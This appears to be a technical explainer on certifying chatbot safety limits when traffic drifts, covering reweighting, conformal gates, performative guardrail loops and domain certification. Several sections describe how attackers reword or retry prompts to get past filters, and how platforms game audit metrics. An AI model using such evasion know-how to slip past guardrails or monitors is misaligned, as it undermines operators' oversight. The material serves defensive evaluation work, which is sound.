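The classifier identifies what users of a virtual assistant want, using the public dataset CLINC150. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they ask for something the assistant doesn't support. These make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the dataset's official test set, so a classifier certified on the pool would receive almost three times the share of out-of-scope requests in the test set.

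Priye and colleagues then varied the share of out-of-scope requests, with a target precision of 90%. When that share was 30%, a policy certified on the old mix of requests had a precision of only 75.3%.

If the company knows the new share of out-of-scope requests, it can make the certification data resemble the new traffic. When that share rises from 6.25% to 30%, an out-of-scope request becomes 4.8 times as likely and an in-scope request about three-quarters as likely. Keeping every out-of-scope example and a random 16% of the in-scope examples gives the right mix, but discards about four-fifths of the data. This exact reweighting restored precision to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests. A company would usually have to estimate the weights. When Priye and colleagues estimated them with a second classifier, the original classifier answered 68.7% of requests, but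 its precision was 86.7%, below the target.

They also tried a change that reweighting can't repair, in which they left the requests alone and turned some of the confident correct answers into errors. The chatbot company would cause the same problem by shortening its refund period from 30 days to 14 without telling the bot. Customers would ask the same questions and get the same replies, which would now be wrong. Every request would be as common as before, so all the weights would equal one and reweighting would change nothing.

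Recalibrating on new labels helped at 5% severity, bringing precision to 91.3%, but it roughly halved the share of requests answered, to 51.7%. At 10% severity, no repetition produced a certificate, because even the most confident answers fail about one time in ten, which uses up the whole permitted error rate.

A monitor that labelled 5% of live traffic was too slow to help much, detecting a 2.5% change of this kind within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Small increases are hard to detect in small samples. Suppose experts review 300 live conversations and raise an alarm at seven or more violations. If V is 1%, they have a 3% chance of a false alarm, but if V has doubled to 2%, they miss the increase 61% of the time. With 1,000 conversations and an alarm at 16 violations, they miss the doubling about 15% of the time.

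The refund change doesn't affect containment, because the replies are the same as before. When a change does affect containment, the company has an advantage over Priye and colleagues if software computes all the features, because the company can then check containment without labels in every conversation it is allowed to read.

### How far V can rise

Let P be the distribution the company tested and Q the one it now faces. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Falling outside the fitted envelope is one such event, so

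V in deployment ≤ V in testing + total variation distance.

The confidence parameter β doesn't change, because the distance between the output distributions before and after the traffic change doesn't depend on which sample the company drew. If the model still responds to each conversation in the same way, this distance is at most the distance between the two distributions of user input.

Measuring the distance is harder. The company can train a classifier to tell old conversations from new ones. If the classifier is right 60% of the time on fresh, equal-sized samples, the distance is at least about 20%, since an accuracy of a implies a distance of at least 2a − 1. This is only a lower limit, because a better classifier might be more accurate. An upper limit requires an assumption about how traffic can change.

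One such assumption is that no input becomes more than B times as likely as it was in testing. The same then applies to the inputs that cause violations, even if those are the ones that have grown most, so

V in deployment ≤ B × V in testing.

To keep a limit of ε in deployment, the company has to certify a limit of ε/B in testing, which takes about B times as many conversations. For one score at ε = 1% and β = 5%, the required sample rises from 299 conversations to 598 when B = 2, and to 2,995 when B = 10. The company can't safely use fewer unless it knows which inputs have become more common.

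No value of B works if deployment includes something that never occurs under P. Suppose the company adds a loyalty programme after the test, and 2% of conversations are now about loyalty points. The other 98% follow the old distribution, for which the company certified 0.1%. As with uncertified prompts, the company has to count all of the new traffic as violations:

V in deployment ≤ 98% × 0.1% + 2% = 2.098%.

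Certifying the old traffic at 0.01% instead would take about 30,000 conversations and lower the total only to 2.01%, because a larger old sample does not reduce the 2%. If 149 conversations drawn at random from the new traffic contained no violations, they would be enough on their own to certify a limit of 2%.

The company can get a lower limit by testing the new topic separately. If β is split equally between the two tests, 72 clean loyalty conversations are enough to bound that topic's violation rate at 5%. The topic then adds 0.1% to the overall limit instead of 2%, which brings the limit to about 0.2%. Because each test gets only half of β, the old traffic needs 3,688 clean conversations instead of 2,995. The company must also recognize the new topic and know how common it is.

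### Reweighting the test conversations

Reweighting uses more information than the B-fold bound, because it takes account of which inputs have grown. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, applied it early on to language models, as part of a method for choosing system prompts. Their method needs scored examples from the old distribution and unscored ones from the new:

1. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and use it to estimate the density ratio of each old example, meaning how much more likely the example is under the new distribution.
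2. Keep each old example with a probability proportional to its ratio.
3. Compute the bound from the examples that remain.
4. Loosen the bound to allow for errors in the ratios.

If the largest ratio is B, about one example in B remains after the second step, so the required sample size is about the same as for the B-fold bound.

Zollo and colleagues tested this with 40,000 scored conversations from ordinary chatbot use and about 39,000 unscored prompts from a red-teaming exercise. They computed upper limits on the median toxicity of the model's answers to the red-team prompts. The limit from ordinary traffic alone was 0.00078, which failed because the measured value was slightly higher, at 0.00083. The reweighted limit was 0.01541, which was valid but about 19 times the measured value.

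Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, keeps all the calibration scores and weights each by its density ratio. It also weights the new conversation, whose unknown score it treats as infinite. The threshold is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted violation rate. As with ordinary conformal prediction, the guarantee holds on average over calibration samples.

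Suppose the company has 4,000 calibration scores with an average weight of one and wants δ = 0.1%. If a new conversation is more than about four times as likely in deployment as in testing, its weight exceeds 0.1% of the total, and the threshold becomes infinite. The guarantee then holds because the method accepts any score. A company that uses this method should therefore record how often this happens.

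Both methods assume that the same input still leads to the same distribution of scores, which the refund change violates if the score measures correctness. They also assume that every kind of conversation in deployment occurs in the test data, which the loyalty programme violates. The ratios must be accurate too, and the CLINC results suggest that a certificate can fall short of its target when they are estimated.

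### Envelopes that allow for small movements

Total variation distance ignores how far outputs move. If customers start asking slightly longer questions and every reply grows by five words, the company may want a bound that reflects how small the change is. The Wasserstein distance accounts for this because it is the smallest average distance the observations must move to turn one distribution into the other.

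Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, build this into the fit. They surround each sampled path of a machine with a region of radius R and fit an envelope to the regions instead of the paths. A wait-and-judge bound then limits the probability, ε, that a fresh path could leave the envelope if something pushed it by up to R. If the deployment distribution is within a Wasserstein distance μ of the tested one, then

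V in deployment ≤ ε + μ/R.

The extra term comes from an averaging argument. If observations move by μ on average, at most a share μ/R of them can move farther than R. The rest move by R or less, and ε already accounts for any that a move of that size would take outside.

The company could set the reply-length limit at the longest test reply plus R = 200 words. If every reply grows by five words, μ is 5 and the bound rises by 2.5 percentage points. If 2% of replies grow by 1,000 words and the rest stay the same, μ is 20 and the bound rises by 10 points, although the mixture bound would add only two. A larger R reduces the extra term but also allows longer replies.

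Pantazis and Chong tested the bound on a simulated system with 1,000 sampled paths in each of five experiments. They then slightly changed the distributions of the starting state and the disturbances and drew 3,000 new paths. The observed violation rate stayed below the bound for all three shapes: balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes. They could calculate a valid μ because they had chosen the distributions themselves. A chatbot company would have to guess how much its traffic will change, and the bound is not guaranteed to hold if the guess is too low.

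### Adjusting the limit as traffic arrives

Online recalibration makes no assumption about how traffic changes. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced a conformal version in 2021, and a simple variant shows how the idea works. The company sets a limit L on a harm score between 0 and 1 and chooses a target violation rate δ. After each conversation, it updates the limit:

new L = old L + γ × (1 − δ) after a violation,

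new L = old L − γ × δ otherwise,

where γ is a small step size. Adding up T updates gives

(final L − first L) / γ = number of violations − Tδ.

The limit stays close to the range from 0 to 1. When it is above 1, no score exceeds it, so it falls, and when it is below 0, every score exceeds it, so it rises. If the first limit is between 0 and 1, the average violation rate differs from δ by at most (1 + γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.01 and a million conversations, the difference is at most about 0.01 percentage points. The bound follows from arithmetic alone and holds for every possible sequence of conversations, so it has no β.

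The method keeps violations rare by adjusting the limit, and it guarantees only their long-run average rate, so they can still come in bursts. With δ = 1% and γ = 0.01, about 100 violations in a row raise the limit from the bottom of the scale to the top. The violations then stop, but only because even the most harmful possible score is within the limit.

This may be acceptable for a forecast of reply lengths, but it defeats the purpose of a safety claim, because the client wanted assurance about an envelope established by testing, and that envelope no longer exists. The company could cap the limit, but it would then lose the guarantee, which depends on the limit being free to rise after every violation.

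### Turning unfamiliar requests away

The company could also refuse requests that look unlike anything it tested. If the refusal is a stock reply that lies inside the envelope, the refused conversations can't be violations.

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a gate for language models. Before the model writes anything, a linear classifier reads one of its internal layers and scores how much the request resembles unsupported traffic. The gate rejects requests that score above a conformal threshold calibrated on supported requests only. This guarantees a low rate of wrongly rejected requests as long as future supported traffic is exchangeable with the calibration data. It does not guarantee what share of unsupported requests the gate catches.

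That share varied widely in the experiments. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the average catch rates to the chatbot company, which certified 0.1%. In this example, 2% of its traffic is of an untested kind.

| Supported requests | Unsupported requests | Share caught | Limit on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | German–English translation | 100% | 0.10% |
| Travel | Banking | 94% | 0.22% |
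| Newsgroup posts | Pairs of sentences to compare | 40% | 1.3% |
| Some banking topics | Other banking topics | 4% | 2.0% |

The gate is most useful against requests that are obviously out of place. A new topic within the company's own business, such as loyalty points, is closer to the last row, where the gate caught 4% of unsupported requests. In a separate control test, it rejected about 6% of ordinary supported requests. At that rate, a company with a million conversations a month would turn away roughly 60,000 legitimate ones.

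Li and colleagues also tried a gate based on distance from the supported traffic. It caught 18% of the unsupported banking topics, but it rejected essentially all of 500 supported banking requests that another model had paraphrased. Real customers also word the same request in different ways. The guarantee on wrongful rejections didn't cover the paraphrases because the calibration data contained none like them.

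The company can also use the gate to detect changes in traffic. Li and colleagues keep a running product that starts at 1. Each rejection multiplies it by p₁/p₀ and each acceptance by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the normal limit on the rejection rate and p₁ is a higher rate chosen in advance. They raise an alarm when the product reaches 1/α. If the rejection rate never exceeds p₀, the probability of a false alarm is at most α, however long the monitor runs.

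Suppose p₀ is 5% and 2% of traffic shifts to a new kind of conversation that the gate rejects 94% of the time. The overall rejection rate rises to 6.8%. With p₁ set to that rate and α = 5%, the monitor would typically need about 1,000 conversations to raise an alarm, which a busy chatbot handles within an hour. If the gate rejects only 4% of the new kind, the overall rejection rate doesn't rise, so the monitor can't detect the change.

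### How fast chatbot use changes

Several companies and researchers have measured how the mix of chatbot use changes over time. Anthropic (2026) compared a million Claude.ai conversations from February 2026 with a sample from November 2025. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Winter breaks explain part of the fall in coursework, so some of it may reverse. New, more casual users also contributed.

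ChatGPT use has shifted in a similar direction. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes a steady decline in the work-related share of messages on consumer accounts from July 2024 to December 2025. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that by June 2025, writing had fallen from 36% to 24% of messages and information-seeking had risen from 14% to 24%.

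Hicke and Tomlinson report that simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Bing Copilot conversations between April and September 2024. Over the same period, website navigation fell from 5.3% to 1.7% and text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. In WildChat, text generation rose from 22.8% to 55.3% between March 2023 and August 2024.

These figures are lower bounds on both the total variation distance and B. Splitting traffic into a few categories can hide differences but can't create them. The same is true of labelling mistakes if the same labeller handles both samples.

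| Service | Total variation distance, at least | B, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, three months | 7% | 1.2 |
| ChatGPT, up to June 2025 | 12% | 1.7 |
| Bing Copilot, six months | 17% | 1.9 |
| WildChat, about 18 months | 33% | 2.4 |

With a distance of 7%, the total variation bound would raise a 1% certificate to 8%. The values of B are more encouraging. Anthropic also found that almost all the tasks in its February sample had appeared in earlier ones, which suggests that traffic changed more through the mix of familiar tasks than through new ones, although a familiar task can still involve unfamiliar questions.

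The wording of prompts changes as well. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared English WildChat prompts from different times between April 2023 and May 2024. They used MAUVE, an embedding-based similarity score that is near 1 when two sets of text are alike. Random splits of the data scored 0.96 on average, but earlier and later prompts scored 0.54, and the score fell as the time gap grew. In a small manual review, later prompts tended to be longer and to give more explicit formatting instructions. MAUVE can't be converted into either bound, but the result shows that prompts changed in ways that a few broad topics might miss.

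Some changes are sudden. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia grew to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. Expanding into a new region could change traffic just as suddenly. Seegmiller and Preum found an average similarity of only 0.05 between English prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo.

The people using a service also change. OpenAI reports that in France and Czechia, the share of messages from users aged 35 or older rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute most of the change at Bing Copilot to new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. A company could therefore detect drift early by testing a separate sample of recent sign-ups before they make up much of its traffic.

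### How often to recertify

Suppose the chatbot company's traffic drifts at the rate measured on Claude.ai, 7 percentage points of total variation distance in 13 weeks, or about 0.08 points a day. If the company certifies a limit of ε₀ on V and wants V to stay below ε, the certificate lasts until the drift reaches ε − ε₀.

A lower ε₀ makes each certificate last longer but requires a larger test. The number of conversations per test is roughly proportional to 1/ε₀, and the number of tests per year to 1/(ε − ε₀). The total is smallest when ε₀ is half of ε. With β = 5% for each test and no violations, the schedule is:

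| Limit to maintain (ε) | Limit to certify (ε₀) | Conversations per test | Certificate lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 119 | 32 days |
| 2% | 1% | 299 | 13 days |
| 1% | 0.5% | 598 | 6.5 days |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 5,990 | 16 hours |

Halving the limit makes each test about twice as large and the tests twice as frequent, so the total number of conversations roughly quadruples. Maintaining a 1% limit for a year takes 57 tests and about 34,000 conversations. If the company wants 95% confidence that all 57 certificates are true, each test needs 1,405 conversations instead of 598.

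The schedule is also optimistic, because the true distance is at least 7 points and may be larger. If the company spreads its sampling over four weeks, as in the procedure for sampling live conversations, traffic at the end of that period differs from the period's average by about 1.1 points, so a certificate meant to maintain 1% would expire before the company could issue it.

The density-ratio bound allows a far less demanding testing schedule from the same data. Personal use grew by a factor of 1.2, and no other category grew. If only the mix of categories changed, B is 1.2 for the whole 13 weeks. The company can then certify 0.83% with 358 conversations and maintain 1% for the full quarter. To allow for another 0.2% of traffic of an untested kind, it needs 448 conversations.

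The choice between weekly and quarterly testing therefore depends on whether conversations within each category stay the same. On Claude.ai they probably changed, since the new personal conversations included more questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance. The company could use finer categories and take B from the one that grew fastest, but measuring growth in rare categories requires large samples.

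A reasonable schedule would be a quarterly test based on the density ratio, plus an immediate retest after any event that brings in new kinds of conversation, such as a new product, a new country or a change in who can sign up. Between tests, software can count violations in all readable conversations every day. This count needs no assumption about drift, but it shows a rise in V only after customers have seen the replies, and it misses any harm that takes an expert to judge.

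## Users who adapt to the guardrail

The traffic changes measured so far would have happened whatever the company certified, but a guardrail can also change traffic. If the chatbot company adds a filter that blocks harmful requests, some blocked users will reword their requests and try again. The filter then receives prompts that were rare or absent when the company fitted it.

*Performative Scenario Optimization*, by Quanyan Zhu and Zhengye Han (March 2026), calls such a problem "performative" because the decision changes the data it depends on.

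### A filter fitted to the traffic it provokes

Zhu and Han's filter is linear. It multiplies each number in a prompt's embedding by a weight and adds up the results, then lets the prompt through if the total is positive and blocks it if negative. For a margin of safety, they want benign prompts to score at least +1 and malicious ones −1 or lower. Any other score counts as a violation, so a malicious prompt that scores −0.5 is a violation even though the filter blocks it.

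The company repeats four steps:

1. Deploy the current filter, w_t.
2. Draw N independent prompts from the traffic that this filter provokes.
3. Find the smallest weights that give every sampled prompt the required margin.
4. Deploy the result as w_{t+1} and start again.

The convex scenario theorem applies to the third step because each sampled prompt puts a linear, and therefore convex, constraint on the new weights. The theorem holds however the old filter influenced the prompts, as long as the draws are independent. With a 768-number embedding, d = 768, so reaching ε = 1% and β = 5% takes about 81,400 prompts per round. Someone has to label each prompt as malicious or benign.

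The company repeats the loop to reach a fixed point, a filter that is the best choice for the traffic users send in response to it. Once the company reaches one, refitting changes nothing. Zhu and Han prove that a fixed point exists under continuity conditions, provided that some filter meets the target for every kind of traffic users can send in response to the filters.

Zhu and Han need a contraction to show that the loop reaches the fixed point. This means that the best responses to the traffic provoked by any two filters differ by at most K times the distance between those filters, with K below 1. There is then only one fixed point, and each exact refit multiplies the filter's distance from it by at most K. With K = 0.5, ten refits reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. K is larger when traffic reacts strongly to the filter and smaller when the requirements leave plenty of slack.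 Zhu and Han don't compute K for their guardrail, so they are assuming that it is below 1.

Another difficulty with their convergence proof for sampled prompts is its assumption that a filter fitted to more and more prompts approaches the best filter for the chosen ε. The fitted filter must satisfy every sampled scenario, as Geng and Xie describe, so its average violation probability is at most d/(N + 1), which goes to zero as N grows. But the best filter for ε = 10% would normally have a violation probability of 10%.

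Suppose there is one feature, and prompts are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 units from zero on their correct side. Allowing 10% of them to miss the margin requires a weight of 1.67, whereas fitting larger and larger samples pushes the weight towards 2. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) places scenario solutions between worst-case designs and designs that allow a violation rate of ε. The loop may still settle, but not necessarily at the fixed point in the theorem. The guarantee for each round is unaffected.

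### One round behind

That guarantee covers the new filter under the traffic provoked by the old one. Write V(w, traffic from u) for the violation probability of filter w when filter u is in place. The scenario theorem gives, with confidence 1 − β,

V(w_{t+1}, traffic from w_t) ≤ ε.

After deployment, the company needs a bound on V(w_{t+1}, traffic from w_{t+1}). One of Zhu and Han's assumptions supplies the missing step, although they don't state the resulting bound. They assume that replacing filter u with filter u′ changes the violation probability of any given filter by at most L times the distance between u and u′. L measures how sensitive traffic is to the filter. Taking u = w_t and u′ = w_{t+1} gives

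V(w_{t+1}, traffic from w_{t+1}) ≤ ε + L × ‖w_{t+1} − w_t‖.

The confidence stays at 1 − β because the assumption holds for every filter at once, including one chosen from the sample. The bound has the same form as the total variation bound for drifting traffic, but here the company's own update causes the shift.

If ε is 1%, L is 0.5 and the weights move by 0.1, the bound for the deployed filter is 6%. In a loop with K = 0.5 and no sampling error, the extra term halves each round, from 5 percentage points to about 0.16 after five more rounds. In practice, every new sample moves the weights a little, so the term doesn't vanish at a finite sample size.

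The company can measure how far the weights moved, but L depends on how people will react to filters the company hasn't deployed yet. It can avoid using L by deploying the new filter, waiting for users to respond, and running a holdout test on the new traffic, which takes only 299 clean prompts at ε = 1% and β = 5%. The filter is uncertified while the company waits, and the result lasts only if users have finished adapting. In Zhu and Han's model, they always have, because traffic depends only on the current filter. Real users may take weeks to find a weakness in a filter that hasn't changed.

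Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, instead allow for the reaction before each update. Their method adjusts a single threshold. It starts at a setting so cautious that it makes no errors of the kind being controlled, such as sending every request to a human, and relaxes in steps. Each new threshold must satisfy

measured error + allowance for sampling + τ × change in threshold ≤ target.

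If τ is at least as large as the true sensitivity, the company can have its chosen level of confidence that every threshold in the sequence meets the target. For example, if the target is 5%, τ is 1, and the first two terms add up to 3% at the proposed threshold, the company can relax the threshold by at most 0.02 in that step.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested this on a credit-scoring dataset with simulated applicants, who lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough for automatic approval. The target error was 30%, with 2,000 samples per round. The sensitivity was at most 1.38. The final error stayed below the target when τ was at least 1.38, and also for some smaller values, including 0.5.

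As with the Wasserstein distance, a chatbot company would have to guess the sensitivity. A smooth limit may also be the wrong model of an attack, because if one person finds a way past the filter and shares it, the miss rate can jump without any change in the threshold.

### An attacker who helps the filter

Zhu and Han's case study gives the attacker a formula. An attacker starts with a prompt ξ₀ and rewrites it as ξ, which maximizes

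y⟨w, ξ⟩ − cost of moving from ξ₀ to ξ.

Here ⟨w, ξ⟩ is the filter's score, and y is +1 for benign prompts and −1 for malicious ones. The filter classifies a prompt correctly, with the required margin, when y⟨w, ξ⟩ is at least 1. The attacker is therefore maximizing y⟨w, ξ⟩, which the filter needs to be large.

The sign appears to be a mistake, and it carries through the rest of the calculation. The optimal rewrite adds α‖w‖² to the margin, where α is positive and depends on the size of the weights. The chance constraint then requires the original prompts to have a margin of only 1 − α‖w‖², so adaptation makes the defender's job easier in this model.

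A one-feature example shows how much the sign matters. Put every benign prompt at +0.5 and every malicious one at −0.5, so the smallest adequate weight is 2. We use the paper's suggested α = 1/(λ + κ‖w‖) with λ = κ = 1. (The paper calls α increasing, but this formula decreases. The distance that a prompt moves, α‖w‖, does increase and levels off.)

With a weight of 2, prompts move by two-thirds. Under the published sign, a malicious prompt moves from −0.5 to −1.17, and its score falls from −1 to −2.33, deeper into the blocked region. With the sign reversed, the prompt moves to +0.17 and the filter lets it through. Benign prompts are still at +0.5, so no weight can separate the two groups, and the refitting step has no solution.

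Reversing the sign doesn't always defeat the filter. If rewriting is hard enough that no prompt can move by more than 0.25 (κ = 4), a stable filter exists, but its weight is about 3.8 instead of 2. A correct model would therefore require knowing how far an attacker can alter a prompt and still get what they wanted from it.

The published version also illustrates the gap between rounds. The paper's formula moves benign prompts outward too, so after the first response both groups are 1.17 from zero and the loop reduces the weight to 0.86. At that weight, every sampled prompt has the required margin. But a smaller weight leads to a smaller response, so once the company deploys it, prompts are only 0.96 from zero and their scores have magnitude 0.82, which is below the required margin. The violation rate goes from zero to 100%, although the filter still classifies every prompt correctly. The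 next weights are 1.04 and 0.99, and the loop settles at 1. The jump is this large because all the prompts in each group are identical, which also breaks the assumption that L is finite.

The general theorems don't depend on the attacker's formula, so the wrong sign doesn't affect them, but it removes most of the support that the case study might have given them. The numerical results are plots of the moving prompts, the converging weights and the growing sample size. Zhu and Han report no violation rate and don't name the dataset or the embedding model. Their plots illustrate how such a loop can converge, but give no evidence that a guardrail would withstand people trying to get past it.

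### Average rates and determined users

Even a perfectly estimated average can hide a serious weakness. If one prompt in 1,000 always produces a violation and the others never do, V is 0.1%, but a user who finds one of those prompts gets a violation every time they use it.

Including attacks in the test doesn't change this. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* notes that a certified distribution may contain adversarial prompts, and certifies judges on a dataset of attempts to defeat safety training. As with red-team conversations, the result covers only that mix of attempts, and doesn't extend to someone who studies the deployed judge and devises a new approach.

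Some rules also have no acceptable error rate. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examines an access-control system that must always deny some requests. A conformal gate set to a 5% error rate granted 4.6% of those requests, and one set to 0.5% still granted 0.37%. Both results are consistent with the theorem, which limits the average error rate over all requests that should be refused.

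*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when attackers can keep trying. The guardrail is a language model with written instructions to block or allow each input. The paper's method searches for instructions that let through as many benign inputs as possible while keeping the missed-attack rate below a target, with 90% confidence. On one dataset with a 10% target, the guardrail missed 2% of attacks when each had a single attempt, but it let through only 58% of benign inputs.

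They then allowed up to 100 attempts per attack and counted an attack as successful if any attempt got through. If attempts were independent, a 2% miss rate would rise to 87%. The measured rate stayed at or below 7%, so attacks that failed once mostly kept failing. For a guardrail whose instructions came from an ordinary prompt optimizer, the miss rate rose from 37% with one attempt to 80% with 40.

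Jawad and colleagues call this test a diagnostic and say their certificate doesn't cover adaptive adversaries. The test is still worth running because two guardrails with similar single-attempt rates could differ greatly after 100 attempts.

Companies can adapt as well as users. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) studies platforms that respond to a published audit by changing how harmful content appears in the measurements, while the content stays equally harmful. It warns that conformal coverage degrades silently when platforms adapt in this way. A chatbot company could do the same if it knows which features its client will check.

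### A limit that holds for every prompt

A worst-case guarantee limits what the system does for any input, so it needs no distribution of users and no β. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) provides such a guarantee, called domain certification, against someone getting a specialized chatbot to answer questions outside its subject. The paper's method is called VALID.

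VALID uses two models. A large general model, L, writes the replies. A much smaller guide model, G, has learned only from text within the intended domain. When a user sends a prompt x, L proposes a reply y of n tokens. VALID compares L(y | x), the probability that L gives this reply to this prompt, with G(y), the probability that G would produce the same text without seeing the prompt. It accepts the reply if

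L(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏⁿ × G(y),

where k sets how strict the test is. If the reply fails, L tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system declines to answer.

The guarantee follows almost directly. Take a particular reply y and start with one try. If y fails the test for prompt x, the system never returns it. If y passes, the system returns it with probability L(y | x), which the test has just limited to 2ᵏⁿ × G(y). With up to T tries, the probabilities add up to at most T times as much:

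P(system returns y | x) ≤ T × 2ᵏⁿ × G(y), for every prompt x.

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so rewording the prompt can't raise it. If an attacker makes L very likely to give an off-topic reply, the reply fails the test. The reply passes only if it is unlikely enough under L, and then L will rarely produce it.

Suppose k = 3, which allows a factor of 8 per token, and T = 1. If G assigns each token of a 20-token off-topic reply a probability of one in 1,000, the system returns that reply with probability at most (8/1,000)²⁰, or about 10⁻⁴². If G assigns each token of an on-topic reply a probability of one in five, the limit is above 1, so it does not restrict that reply.

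Emde and colleagues tried this in three domains.

| Intended domain | Large model | Guide model's parameters | Off-topic test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b | 34 million | Film reviews, Bible text and other writing |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b | 109 million | The same, plus other newsgroup topics |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Questions on non-medical subjects |

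They first set k so that the test wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic samples. In all three domains, 95% of off-topic samples then had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. For medical questions, the median limit was 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that the unguarded model gave the same reply to an ordinary prompt.

A domain certificate requires a single limit that holds for every forbidden reply. Nobody can list all of these replies, so Emde and colleagues take the largest limit over their finite off-topic dataset. For medical questions, a limit of 10⁻⁵ required rejecting 15% of on-topic samples. They also measured the loss in performance on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, counting an answer as correct only if the model chose correctly and VALID accepted the correct written answer.

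| Limit on each off-topic reply in the dataset | PubMedQA score | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | – |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% | 9% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% | 35% |

Allowing more tries recovers some of the rejected answers, but ten tries also make every limit ten times higher.

VALID needs the probability of each token in the reply. A company that rents its model may not be able to get these probabilities. Jawad and colleagues report that neither Anthropic's interface for Claude nor OpenAI's reasoning models provide them.

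### What "outside the domain" covers

The limit applies to each exact reply separately. Emde and colleagues suggest that a company handling ten requests a second could certify a limit of about 10⁻⁹ if it can tolerate one reply from its off-topic set per year. That limit is low enough for a single reply, which would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average, but for a set of 1,000 replies the limits add up to about 315 appearances a year.

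The number of possible off-topic replies is vastly larger, because every change of wording creates another one. Adding the limits for all forbidden replies of n tokens gives

T × 2ᵏⁿ × (G's total probability of writing a forbidden reply of that length).

In the medical experiment, VALID separated on-topic from off-topic text best at k = 5.35. At that k, 2ᵏⁿ is about 10³² for 20-token replies, so the total is below 1% only if G's probability of writing any forbidden reply is below 10⁻³⁴, which no feasible sample from G could establish. VALID's certificate therefore doesn't give the chatbot company a worst-case value of V, even though the limits for individual replies are tiny.

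The company also has to decide what to forbid. Emde and colleagues divide everything outside the domain into replies that somebody might want or that could do harm, and text that poses no risk, such as one harmless sentence repeated many times. Only the first group needs a certificate. For a medical chatbot, that group would include advice on tax fraud, and perhaps love poems, which are harmless but cost money to generate.

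VALID may not block harmful replies within the domain, because G may give an ordinary probability to a reply with the wrong refund deadline. Emde and colleagues say that a small guide model may be unable to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and that VALID probably can't align a model with its owner's values. One incident that motivated their work was a supermarket's meal planner suggesting a recipe for chlorine gas. A guide model trained on recipes might also give much of that text an ordinary probability.

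G also scores the reply without the question. "Once a year" is a sensible answer about filing tax returns and bad advice about showering, but VALID gives both the same limit. Training L to repeat the subject in its answers would help, because "You should shower once a year" looks much less like tax advice. Longer replies also generally help, since the limit shrinks with every token when k is strict enough. Short off-topic replies were one reason the limits separated on-topic from off-topic text less clearly in the medical experiment than in the other two.
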